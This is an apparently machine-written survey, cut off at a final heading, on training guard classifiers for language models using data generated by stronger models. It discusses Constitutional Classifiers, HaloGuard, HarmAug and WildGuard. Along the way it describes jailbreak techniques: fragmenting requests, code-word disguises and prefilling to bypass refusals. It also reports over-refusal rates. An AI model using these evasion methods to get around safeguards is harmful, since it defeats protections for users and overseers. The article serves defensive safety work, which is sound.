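# Training guard classifiers on synthetic data from the stronger model they protect

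## Guard classifiers and the idea of training them on a stronger model's output

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that screens the use of a large language model for prohibited content. It usually runs beside a larger model, the guarded model, and scores users' prompts, the guarded model's answers, or both. If a score is too high, the system refuses the prompt or stops the answer. Guards cover subjects such as weapons, planned crimes, self-harm and sexual content, and each developer decides what to prohibit within them.

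Training a guard takes thousands of correctly labeled conversations, both harmful and harmless. Developers can collect these from real traffic or pay people to write them, but they now often generate them with another language model. This model, called the generator, is usually more capable than the guard and is often related to the guarded model.

### What a guard adds to safety training

Developers also train the guarded model itself to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or prompting method that gets the model to help with such requests anyway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own refused 14% of them, while the system with guards on the model's input and output refused more than 95%.

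Those prompts were hard by design. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind that announcement, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) kept only prompts that worked on a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. The earlier 14% therefore does not describe ordinary misuse. In the paper's second comparison, on a sample of prompts from human attackers, the helpful-only model produced prohibited content in about 16% of attempts and the safety-trained model in about 14%. An input guard reduced the rate to 2%, and input and output guards together reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without guards, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guards.

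Developers could instead train the guarded model more heavily against known attacks. Sharma and colleagues tried this first and found that the gains did not transfer reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. A separate guard also does not change the guarded model's training, so a developer can replace either one without replacing the other.

An input classifier checks only the prompt, and an output classifier checks only the answer. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built predicts after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can cut it off partway. Each type of classifier checks only half of the conversation, which attackers exploited. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a request across harmless-looking fragments, and others in which the guarded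 model answers in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Such an answer looks harmless without the prompt that set up the code.

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. In tests with human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues counted 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against an exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of guards. The exchange classifier's rate was a little under half the pair's, but a count of two makes that ratio imprecise, and the two systems protected different Claude models. The exchange classifier also took about 50% more compute to run than the pair.

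### Scores, thresholds and measures

A guard's output is a score, typically a probability that the text is harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Three measures describe the result:

- The **detection rate**, also known as the true-positive rate or recall, is the number of harmful items the guard flags divided by all harmful items.
- The **false-positive rate** is the number of harmless items the guard flags divided by all harmless items.
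- The **attack success rate** is the number of attempts that obtain the prohibited content divided by all attempts.

The attack success rate measures the guard and the guarded model together. An attack that gets past the guard can still fail because the model refuses, or because the disguise has made its answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. The rate also depends on what the tester counts as success. In their contest for human attackers, Sharma and colleagues required at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give, while their automated test required less detail but added other checks. Attack success rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

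Lowering a guard classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless users. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype that held up well in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of human attacks, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much to deploy. For the next version, they first set limits on false positives, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and then chose the thresholds with the highest detection rate within those limits. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

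Even a small false-positive rate matters because harmful prompts are rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI involved self-harm. If a guard detected 95% of such prompts and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, then out of a million prompts it would flag 380 of the 400 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in fourteen would be correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would flag only about 500 harmless prompts.

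False alarms from guard classifiers burden people doing legitimate work, as a recent case in computer security illustrates. After an Amazon report described a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it succeeds in over 99% of cases. According to The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

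In security work, the same request can be proper from one person and dangerous from another, and no threshold applied to the text alone can distinguish the two cases. Anthropic therefore varies the blocks by user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on ten cyber-operation challenges, with five attempts at each. Under the ordinary safeguards, the system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the settings for verified defenders, it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With the settings for authorised attack testers, it blocked none, and the model completed 34.

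### Why developers generate the data

Rarity is also the first obstacle to collecting training data. Markov and colleagues used active learning, which uses the current classifier to select the traffic most worth labelling. For threatening hate speech, this raised the share of true examples in the sample 22-fold, from 0.03% to 0.67%, but more than 99% of the labelling effort still went to other material. Datasets collected by hand also contain few examples of rare categories. Of the 13,997 prompts in the dataset for the first Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, 89 concerned suicide and self-harm and 166 concerned guns and illegal weapons.

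Collecting training data from people is also slow and expensive. According to *Fence* (2026), which describes a method for training small guards, the lack of adversarial examples is a major obstacle, and human annotation at the necessary scale is often infeasible. Organising skilled attackers takes even longer. To test their prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part, and paid out $95,000. They received 113 jailbreak reports. These reports are useful for testing, but they would make a small training set, and they cover only attacks that worked on one system at one time.

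The material is also hazardous and private. Someone who writes a realistic answer about chemical weapons has to know the subject, and the finished answer must be kept secure. Human data work can also leave gaps in protection. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. OpenAI could not share its test set of real user traffic for privacy and legal reasons, and Sharma and colleagues took their harmless examples from outside contractors instead of users.

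A generator avoids many of these problems. It can write ten thousand examples of a rare category overnight, even if that category has never been seen in traffic. Generated weapons advice still needs to be stored securely. The more serious concern, which *Fence* also raises, is that generated text may not resemble real use in its meaning or its mix of cases.

### What the generator supplies

A generator can supply examples, labels and disguises, and a developer may take any of these from a model and the rest from elsewhere.

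Sharma and colleagues started from a constitution, a list of natural-language rules describing what content to block and what to allow. For example, one rule permits recipes for mustard and another forbids recipes for mustard gas. They then used a helpful-only model to write the training examples, which were prompts covering all the rules and both harmful and harmless answers.

A label records whether an example is harmful. The easiest way to assign one is to label an example harmful if the developer asked for a harmful one. This fails whenever the generator refuses, drifts off the subject or writes something milder than the developer wanted. Another model can grade the text instead. When Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their later classifiers, they replaced the labels from the generation process with scores from a larger guard, and performance stayed about the same.

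Disguising a training example means changing its form but keeping its meaning. Anthropic's researchers translated and paraphrased their examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and prompted a model to invent new attacks. Attackers disguise their requests, so a guard trained only on plain requests is unprepared for them.

The "stronger model" that generates the training data is often not literally the guarded model. A model with thorough safety training tends to refuse to write harmful examples, so developers use helpful-only versions. Even then, Sharma and colleagues had to filter accidental refusals out of the data. In their deployable system, guards based on Claude 3.5 Haiku protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas in the prototype both the guard and the guarded model were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The generator can also be an outside model. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026)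 describes a guard trained on data from 74 open-source models, each of which wrote harmful examples paired with hard negatives, harmless examples that look like harmful ones.

### From supplement to main source

In 2022, Markov and colleagues were already supplementing labelled traffic with generated data in OpenAI's moderation system. They prompted GPT-3 to write examples for categories such as self-harm, where they had almost no data, and later to write variations on the few real examples they had found. They also curated 69,000 examples, built partly from templates, that paired the same insulting phrase with a group of people or with an object such as a blanket. These were meant to keep the classifier from treating a group's name as hateful in itself.

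The researchers scored each classifier on real traffic by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises performance over all thresholds. For hateful content, training on public data alone gave 0.417. Adding the curated examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the same steps gave 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621. For graphic violence, the curated examples lowered the score. In a separate trial, the researchers added twice as much uncurated generated text as they had labelled data, and performance fell. They suspected that wrong labels were the cause. So in 2022 generated data helped to start a classifier and fix particular faults, but most of the improvement came from real traffic. GPT-3 wrote far worse text than today's generators do, which limits how far this result applies to them. OpenAI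 has since moved to layered screening for high-risk subjects. Cunningham and colleagues describe such systems, in which a fast topic filter decides which conversations go to a classifier that needs more compute.

Llama Guard is a natural baseline for later guards because people supplied most of its data. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that people had written for an earlier Anthropic dataset on harmlessness. An internal version of Meta's Llama model wrote the answers, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team, its staff of professional attackers, labelled the prompts and answers by hand. The model supplied no labels and no deliberately disguised text. Open guards since then have used more generated data. *BARRED* (2026) describes the usual practice as mixing generated examples with curated safety datasets, and proposes training a guard only on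 data generated from a written policy and a handful of unlabelled examples.

Constitutional Classifiers (January 2025) made generated data the core of its method. The constitution determined what the generator wrote, so when the researchers found a weakness, they could change the rules or the disguises and produce a new training set without collecting anything by hand. Harmless examples from contractors only supplemented the generated data, the reverse of OpenAI's proportions three years earlier. In the January 2026 successor system, Cunningham and colleagues kept this data source and mainly changed the design around it. An activation probe, a simple classifier that takes little compute and reads the guarded model's internal activations, now screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

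The newest method does part of the job without a separate guard. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation just after it has answered. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the classifier is also a model, these figures measure agreement between two models more than accuracy. The method monitors conversations but does not block them, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* explains, so real-time guards stay in place. But Zhang and colleagues also report that the assessments improve as the models do, which puts a small guard at a disadvantage because its understanding is limited by its training data.

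### Two questions about generated data

A guard trained on a stronger model's output receives only text and labels, so it may not learn all that the stronger model understands about harm. It can fit the labels by learning what makes a request harmful or by learning features that happen to correlate with the label. Markov and colleagues found the second kind of learning in their own classifier, which gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets. Generated text has its own recurring patterns, and a guard could learn those just as easily.

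*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which studies a guard that its developers keep updating in use, observes that new jailbreaks typically put a familiar harmful aim into an unfamiliar form. If so, a guard that has learned to recognise the aim has some chance against forms it has not met, but it will still tend to miss kinds of attack that its generator never wrote or wrongly labelled as harmless. These gaps can be called inherited blind spots, and partial coverage in the training data may not remove them. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up coded communication, but attackers later got code words past guards trained by the same method.

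## Writing the rules and generating the first examples

The idea of a constitution comes from Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which Anthropic used written principles to train Claude itself. Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers describes the two methods as similar. A guard's rules, however, serve mainly as instructions to the generator, so wherever they leave something open, what the guard learns depends on the generator's judgement.

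### Rules for what to block and what to allow

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons and has two parts. The harmful part is short. It covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and about evading the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. The harmless part is much longer and lists more than a hundred topics in three groups:

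- **Harmless chemistry**, such as the properties of household chemicals, the chemistry of baking and school laboratory procedures.
- **Harmful requests outside chemistry**, such as phishing, counterfeiting money and writing ransomware.
- **Harmless requests outside chemistry**, such as gardening advice and making a sandwich.

Phishing and counterfeiting count as harmless only in the sense that this particular guard should ignore them. Other safeguards have to deal with them.

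Some of the harmless entries repeat the wording of harmful rules in an innocent setting. The harmful list mentions purification, scaling up production and developing release systems, while the harmless list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. These entries are probably meant to keep the guard from treating such phrases as signs of harm by themselves.

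*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open guard for user prompts that follows the same method with far more detailed rules. Its constitution has 29 harmful policies and 17 harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful policy names the behaviour to block and the related uses to allow, and its subcategories list the vocabulary the two share. The entry for arson, for example, lists "accelerant" and "ignition point" as shared terms, and names fire investigation and fire-science teaching as the legitimate uses most easily confused with arson. The developers allow only narrow exceptions for chemical weapons, but broad ones for drugs and fraud, which people often have good reasons to discuss.

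### From a rule to labelled examples

Sharma and colleagues had the helpful-only model write the queries first, then harmful and harmless answers to each. They prompted a second model to remove accidental refusals. They withheld some details of the process for security reasons.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that an online shop has a chat assistant that can look up orders, and the shop wants a guard to prevent it from revealing customers' addresses. The rule might be to block requests for a customer's address and answers that disclose one, but allow questions about delivery, changing an address and how the shop stores addresses. A generator could write the following requests from this rule.

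| Generated request | Kind of example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana Petrov placed an order with you last week. Which address did you send it to?" | Forbidden request | Harmful |
| "I placed an order last week and then moved house. How do I change the address?" | Hard negative | Harmless |
| "Does the green lamp come with a bulb?" | Plainly harmless request | Harmless |

The hard negative shares most of its vocabulary with the forbidden request, so a guard cannot separate them by looking for words such as "order" and "address". It has to recognize what the person is asking for. The question about the lamp gives the guard an example of ordinary traffic.

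The generator then writes the answers. A harmful answer to the question about Ana Petrov gives an invented street and house number, while a harmless one explains that the shop emails every buyer a tracking link. From examples of both kinds, an output classifier learns to flag a disclosed address and ignore other talk about orders.

A real training set needs tens of thousands of such examples. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, generated that many for classifiers of chemical and cyber harm. A helpful-only model first wrote ten one-sentence descriptions of users and 200 scenarios, half to block and half to allow. The researchers asked for users who could plausibly appear in either kind of conversation, so that the user description would reveal little about the label. For each combination of user, scenario and label, the model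 then wrote 15 exchanges, with typing errors and unclear phrasing like those of real users.

The maximum was 10 × 200 × 2 × 15, or 60,000 exchanges, which is 300 for each of the 200 scenarios. The model produced 53,333, and 46,623 remained after a stronger model checked them. Because all the exchanges come from those 200 scenarios, a type of misuse that the scenarios leave out is likely to be missing from the whole training set.

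HaloGuard's developers try to control this variety more directly. They combine each subcategory with several ways of asking (a direct request, a role-play or a hypothetical question), several levels of detail and several formats. They can then count the examples for each combination and generate more where there are too few.

Generated prompts tend to be cleaner and more explicit than real ones. To make them look less machine-written, the developers also give the generator prompts from public datasets as examples of tone and length. The generator tends to write longer prompts than requested, so the developers compensate by requesting shorter ones.

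### Removing refusals

Suppose the developer asks the shop's generator for an answer that discloses Ana Petrov's address, but it writes "I'm sorry, I can't share customer details." If the pipeline labels the text by what the developer asked for, this refusal enters the training set as a harmful answer. With enough such examples, an output classifier could learn to block the guarded model's refusals.

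Sharma and colleagues say that removing refusals and off-topic answers is crucial, because either can make the guard worse. This recommendation is part of a list of practical advice, not all of which they tested in controlled experiments.

The refusal filter can also miss refusals in other languages. HaloGuard's training data covers 46 languages, and a model asked to translate a harmful prompt sometimes refuses in the target language. The developers' original filter looked for English phrases, so it missed a refusal in Swahili, which entered the data labeled as harmless. Their new filter converts each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with those of 16 standard refusals. It drops any text whose similarity to one of them exceeds 0.72. This cutoff falls well between the scores for genuine content, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, and those for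 refusals in other languages, which ranged from 0.85 to 0.95.

After a developer filters out a generator's refusals, the examples it refused to write are still missing. If the generator refuses most often on the most harmful requests, those requests will be the rarest in the filtered data unless the developer generates more of them.

### Why harmless rules help a guard catch attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested the value of the harmless rules by training classifiers without the examples generated from those rules. The training data still included a fixed pool of ordinary harmless prompts and answers. Including the examples from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%.

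Training on harmless examples can help a guard catch attacks because false positives limit how low developers can set its threshold. Let *s*(*x*) be the guard's score for a prompt *x*, and let *α* be the highest false-positive rate the developer accepts. The threshold *t* is the lowest value at which the share of harmless prompts with *s*(*x*) > *t* is no more than *α*. If training lowers the scores of the most suspicious-looking harmless prompts, *t* can fall, and the guard catches more attacks even if their scores stay the same.

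For example, suppose a developer tests a guard on 1,000 harmless prompts and accepts at most five false alarms. If six chemistry homework questions score above 0.9, the threshold has to be higher than 0.9, and a disguised attack that scores 0.7 gets through. Now suppose the developer trains the guard on harmless chemistry, after which the homework questions score 0.3 and only five harmless prompts score above 0.5. The threshold can drop to 0.5, and the guard catches the attack.

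Sharma and colleagues think this probably caused the improvement. Their deployable system could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on the benchmark of harmless prompts. On single WildChat prompts, the whole system's false-positive rate could be at most 5%.

Some of the gain from including the harmless rules may have come from the additional training data rather than the rules' content. The experiment removed training data along with the rules, and the same researchers found that classifiers trained on more data were more robust.

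In a further experiment, they removed the three groups of harmless rules one at a time and retrained the classifiers. Each removal clearly reduced performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers.

Besides examples of harmless chemistry and ordinary conversation, a chemistry guard needs examples of harmful requests outside chemistry. An experiment by Martin and Roger suggests why. They trained a model to detect cyber attacks, with a prompt that asked only about cyber attacks, but the trained model also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. They call this "overflowing": the model learns a broader category than its developers intended. In the same way, a guard for the shop's addresses might start to flag a request for a fake receipt, which is dishonest but reveals no address. Counterexamples from other kinds of harm teach the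 guard that those harms fall outside its subject.

The guard can also inherit a broader idea of harm from the model it is built on. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a base model, which has had only its initial training on text. Models with general safety training did worse, perhaps because they had already learned to treat all talk of explosives, for example, as harmful. But helpful-only versions also did worse than the base model, so learned caution can't fully explain the difference.

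Most of HaloGuard's data is harmless. Of about 1.26 million records, 48% are harmless but resemble what a particular rule prohibits, 17% are ordinary harmless prompts, and 35% are harmful. The developers use the first group to reduce false alarms on prompts that look prohibited, such as a question about preventing fraud, and the second to reduce false alarms on everyday prompts.

To cover the boundary systematically, the developers pair every harmful subcategory with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless subcategory uses the same vocabulary where possible but has a legitimate purpose, such as history, law or detection. Each harmless subcategory refers to real laws, cases or institutions, and the developers had to correct about 3% of these references.

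In the developers' own tests on seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. They report that it had the best average score, on a measure combining precision and recall, of any open guard they compared, including some more than thirty times larger. The tests measured the complete system, including its disguised and translated examples, so they do not isolate the effect of the paired examples.

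### Adding rules after false alarms

No one can list every harmless topic in advance, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for kinds of harmless prompt that an earlier version of the guard tended to block. They added these as new harmless categories, generated examples and retrained the guard. This reduced false positives in preliminary experiments, though they don't report by how much.

In the shop's case, the guard might block the question "Has the present I sent my sister arrived?" The developer could then add questions about gifts to the harmless rules. The new rule needs a limit, because someone could claim to have sent a gift to find out where a person lives. The rule might let the assistant confirm the delivery but not say where the parcel went.

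Better rules may not be enough to prevent some false alarms. The deployable classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The harmless list leans towards household and school chemistry, so it may have given the guard too few examples of advanced work. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the guard's limited ability, and larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. Both explanations may be right. More rules can supply examples of advanced harmless chemistry, but a small guard may still be too weak at chemistry to tell such questions from prohibited requests.

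The problem also affects ordinary users, though they notice it less. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On general traffic, the classifiers blocked a much smaller additional share. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still listed targeted generation of examples that teach the intended boundary as future work, even though their system flagged far less traffic.

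### What happens when rules are vague

Suppose the shop's rule is simply "protect customers' privacy". This doesn't specify whether a question about changing an address breaks the rule, so the generator may label such questions inconsistently. If it labels 40% of them harmful, and the guard can't distinguish these from the rest, the guard minimises its training error by scoring them all at about 0.4. A threshold below 0.4 then blocks all of these questions and one above 0.4 lets them all through, so no threshold matches both labels. If the guard does find a difference, it may be an accident of wording, and a slight rephrasing could change the decision.

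The published constitution also does not define how much detail about chemical weapons is still basic. It allows "very basic or vague information" about them but forbids conversations that cover the production of Schedule 1 chemicals. The generator's examples therefore determine where the line falls.

Sharma and colleagues had trouble with examples close to such a line. For their prototype, they balanced machine-generated attacks with harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. They left this source out of the deployable version because preliminary experiments showed that its harmless examples were too similar to the prohibited categories and made the training data noisier.

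This probably doesn't conflict with HaloGuard's method, which deliberately places harmless examples close to harmful ones. HaloGuard's pairs share a topic and vocabulary but have clearly different purposes, so the rule still determines the label. An example becomes noise when its meaning is so close to the line that two careful readers of the rule could disagree on its label. Martin and Roger made a similar distinction when they asked the generator for ambiguous users but told it to avoid grey areas in the scenarios.

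A rule such as "customers may ask for their own address" is clear but unusable, because the guard cannot tell a customer from an impostor. A better rule for the shop would allow the assistant to explain how to change an address but forbid it to state the one on file, because the guard can recognise either response from the text alone.

Faults in a rule often appear in the generated data before anyone trains a guard. HaloGuard's pipeline checks whether supposedly harmless examples contain usable instructions for causing harm, and a model rewrites those that do. The generation prompt also rules out treating a request as harmless because it presents harmful instructions as fiction or history. The developers keep a record of rejected and rewritten examples. If one policy repeatedly produces harmful material in examples meant to be harmless, they treat this as a sign that the policy or the generation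 prompt needs fixing, since deleting the bad examples would leave the cause in place.

These checks work only on examples that exist, and a broad rule may produce too narrow a range of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that a generator given a coarse instruction produces a few typical cases. The shop's generator, given a rule against "requests for addresses", might write thousands of direct questions about where someone lives, but never a request for a map of last week's deliveries or for the names of all the customers on a street. A classifier trained on these examples could miss the same indirect requests, and test prompts generated from the same rule would not reveal the problem.

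## Choosing the model that writes the training data

The range of examples generated from a rule also depends on which model writes them. A developer can use a helpful-only version of the guarded model, rent a strong model from another company, or combine many models. These options differ in knowledge, refusal behavior, availability and cost.

### What each kind of generator offers

A helpful-only version of the guarded model has the same knowledge as the guarded model. This matters most for an output classifier, which has to recognise the answers the guarded model would give after a successful jailbreak. The helpful-only version's answers are probably similar to these in detail and style.

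Usually only the company that trained the guarded model has a helpful-only version of it. The company has to protect that version closely, since a thief could get harmful help from it without any jailbreak. Using it to write training data mostly adds computing time, because a frontier developer may already keep a helpful-only model for testing, as Sharma and colleagues did.

A strong model from another company may have as much knowledge, and anyone can rent it. But it comes with safety training that the customer can't remove, and often with guards of its own. The provider can also change or withdraw the model, and its terms may limit what customers train on the output. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe an open guard they built partly as a cheaper and more stable alternative to moderation through commercial services. They still relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 to write some of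 the training data and check the labels.

Renting the model is cheap. A hundred thousand examples of 500 tokens each total 50 million tokens, which would cost $500 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Discarded examples and repeated label checks multiply that cost, but it would still be small compared with the $95,000 that Anthropic paid its human attackers.

When a developer combines many models, one may write a kind of request that another never produces, because the models have different training data and tendencies. They may also refuse different things. They are usually open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can run them without a provider's permission. The expense comes from running dozens of models, some very large, and cleaning up output of uneven quality.

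How much expertise the generator needs depends on the subject. Almost any model can write an insulting message or a request to delete someone's files. A realistic answer about producing a nerve agent takes expertise, and a generator without it would fill the training set with mistakes that a capable guarded model wouldn't make.

### Refusals and diluted examples

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) measured how often safety training stops a model from writing harmful examples. They asked Gemma 1.1, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, to write harmful instructions, and sampled 10,000 replies. The model complied in only 13% of them.

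At that rate, a developer who wants 100,000 instructions has to make about 770,000 requests, which is affordable with a small model. The bigger problem is that the model may comply mainly with milder requests, leaving few examples of the worst misuse.

A generator can also comply but write something tamer than the developer wanted, such as a vague threat instead of an attack plan. A refusal filter won't catch this, and even if another model corrects the label to harmless, the dataset still lacks the harmful example.

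Lee and colleagues got around the refusals with prefilling, a known class of jailbreak in which the developer writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Compliance rose to 97%. Asking the model to begin its own reply agreeably did not help, and compliance was only 10%. They suggest that prefilling works because people rarely agree to something and then immediately refuse, so the model has seen few examples of this, and because its safety training rarely penalises what follows an agreement.

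These rates come from a program that searches replies for typical refusal phrases, so even a tame instruction counts as a success. The 97% therefore doesn't measure how harmful the instructions were.

HarmAug then turns the instructions into a training set. For each of 100,000 instructions, one model writes a refusal and another, fine-tuned on a few adversarial examples, writes a harmful answer. HarmAug also keeps each instruction without an answer, so that the guard learns to judge prompts on their own. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta, then labels all three versions.

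Lee and colleagues trained a guard with 435 million parameters, small enough to target mobile phones, on this data and WildGuard's training set. They tested it on four benchmarks, using the area under the precision-recall curve and the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall *R*, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The generated data raised the average area from 0.796 to 0.836 and the average F1 from 0.727 to 0.736.

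Most of the improvement came from two benchmarks. The area rose from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot prompts. It barely changed on HarmBench and fell from 0.834 to 0.827 on the test portion of WildGuard's dataset. The guard sees only a prompt in the first two benchmarks, but a prompt with an answer in the others. The new instructions may therefore have helped mainly with prompts on their own, or with material unlike WildGuard's.

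The small guard also outscored Llama Guard 3, the model that labelled its data, at about a quarter of the running cost. This is less surprising given that the small guard had already scored 0.796 with WildGuard's data alone, above Llama Guard 3's 0.772.

Lee and colleagues then replaced Gemma with each of five other generators in turn, keeping the same prompt and prefilling. Gemma was the smallest of the six, yet its data gave the largest average area. The areas for the others ranged from 0.812, for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to 0.822, for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. The F1 scores ranged from 0.730 to 0.739. A far simpler method, which swaps, inserts and deletes words in existing examples, reached an area of 0.816, higher than that of the base Llama.

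Once prefilling had dealt with the refusals, larger generators were no better than smaller ones. But all six generators had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the same guard labelled everything they wrote, so the experiment can't show whether a frontier model would do better, especially on a technical subject.

Other developers avoid refusals by choosing generators that never learned to refuse or have unlearned it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that models with safety training rarely produce unsafe answers, so the Qwen team at Alibaba had base models such as Qwen2.5-72B write them. Rao and colleagues' generators included three Dolphin models, which are community versions of open models and comply with most requests. Lee and colleagues compared six generators and got the highest F1 score with data from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 100 adversarial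 prompts. An open project can therefore make a rough substitute for a helpful-only model at little expense.

### How developers of open guards made their data

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes one of the earlier open guards to rely mainly on generated data. Gemini first listed harmful topics and typical uses of a chatbot, such as writing an email or report. A model then wrote prompts for combinations of topic, use, type of harm and region. This produced 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-answer pairs. For another 20,000 examples, one model criticised a batch and suggested how to make it more varied or difficult, and a second model wrote new examples from the suggestions.

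The team added 14,000 examples from Anthropic's human-written data, then discarded most of the pool. The 15,000 examples it kept were mainly ones for which an earlier Google model's predictions were uncertain, spread over clusters of similar texts. Three human raters labelled each example, since Gemini did not always write what the team had asked for. The team had requested data spread evenly over four types of harm, but the 4,500 examples set aside for testing contained 895 cases of hate speech and 239 of harassment. The selection step may have caused part of this imbalance.

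WildGuard's training set is larger and mixes more sources. Of its 86,759 items, 75,380 (about 87%) are generated, 1,888 are prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and 9,491 come from datasets that people wrote. Eight models wrote the answers. They received each prompt twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse. GPT-4 then checked the answers, and the researchers moved any that did not match the instruction to the right category, so a refusal from a model told to comply was labelled as a refusal.

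Rao and colleagues also retrained the guard, leaving out one of these sources at a time. Without the generated jailbreak prompts, the F1 score on the jailbreak portion of their own test set fell from 85.5 to 77.1. The average on five public prompt benchmarks fell only from 86.1 to 84.6, even though these prompts and their answers make up nearly half of the training set. Removing the real conversations, about 2% of the data, lowered the same average to 83.9 and the ToxicChat score by 10.3 points.

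The researchers generated their test set with the same process as the training data, so classifiers trained on that data have an advantage on it. ToxicChat consists of prompts from real users. A small amount of real traffic apparently provided something that 75,000 generated items did not.

The Qwen team's dataset is more than ten times the size of WildGuard's. The team started from seed prompts for each category and had models write more, using a list of keywords to vary the vocabulary. It also generated pairs that share a sentence structure, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Since many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, the team collected reasoning text from its own models and DeepSeek's.

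| Guard | Parameters | Generators | Training data | Generated share | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShieldGemma* | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Mainly Gemini | 10,500 examples | About 90% of the pool before selection | The 9-billion model's average area under the precision-recall curve is 10.8 points above the first Llama Guard's on two outside benchmarks |
| WildGuard, by Rao and colleagues | 7 billion | GPT-4 and a group of eight models | 86,759 items | About 87% | F1 of 86.1 on five public prompt benchmarks, against 84.6 for GPT-4 |
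| Qwen3Guard, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Qwen and DeepSeek models, among others | Over 1.19 million samples | Mixture of human and generated data | F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks for the largest model |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion | 74 open models | 935,405 user requests and 274,034 answers | All | F1 of 97.0 on its own test of user requests and 91.3 on outside data, for the largest model |

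The headline results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the four recipes. But the Qwen team ran several guards on the same seven English benchmarks. The average scores were 70.4 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, 75.9 for Meta's Llama Guard 4, 82.9 for Nvidia's NemoGuard and 85.8 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 4 scored below its predecessor, Llama Guard 3 (79.4).

Qwen3Guard's average of 90.0 uses the better of two settings on each benchmark. The guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and a developer can count controversial content as either safe or unsafe. With one setting throughout, the average is about 86, almost the same as WildGuard's, although WildGuard is a year older and was trained on far less data. The benchmarks also define harm differently, and a guard loses points wherever its own rules differ from a benchmark's. We therefore can't tell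 from these scores which generator was best.

### SingGuard-NSFA and its 74 generators

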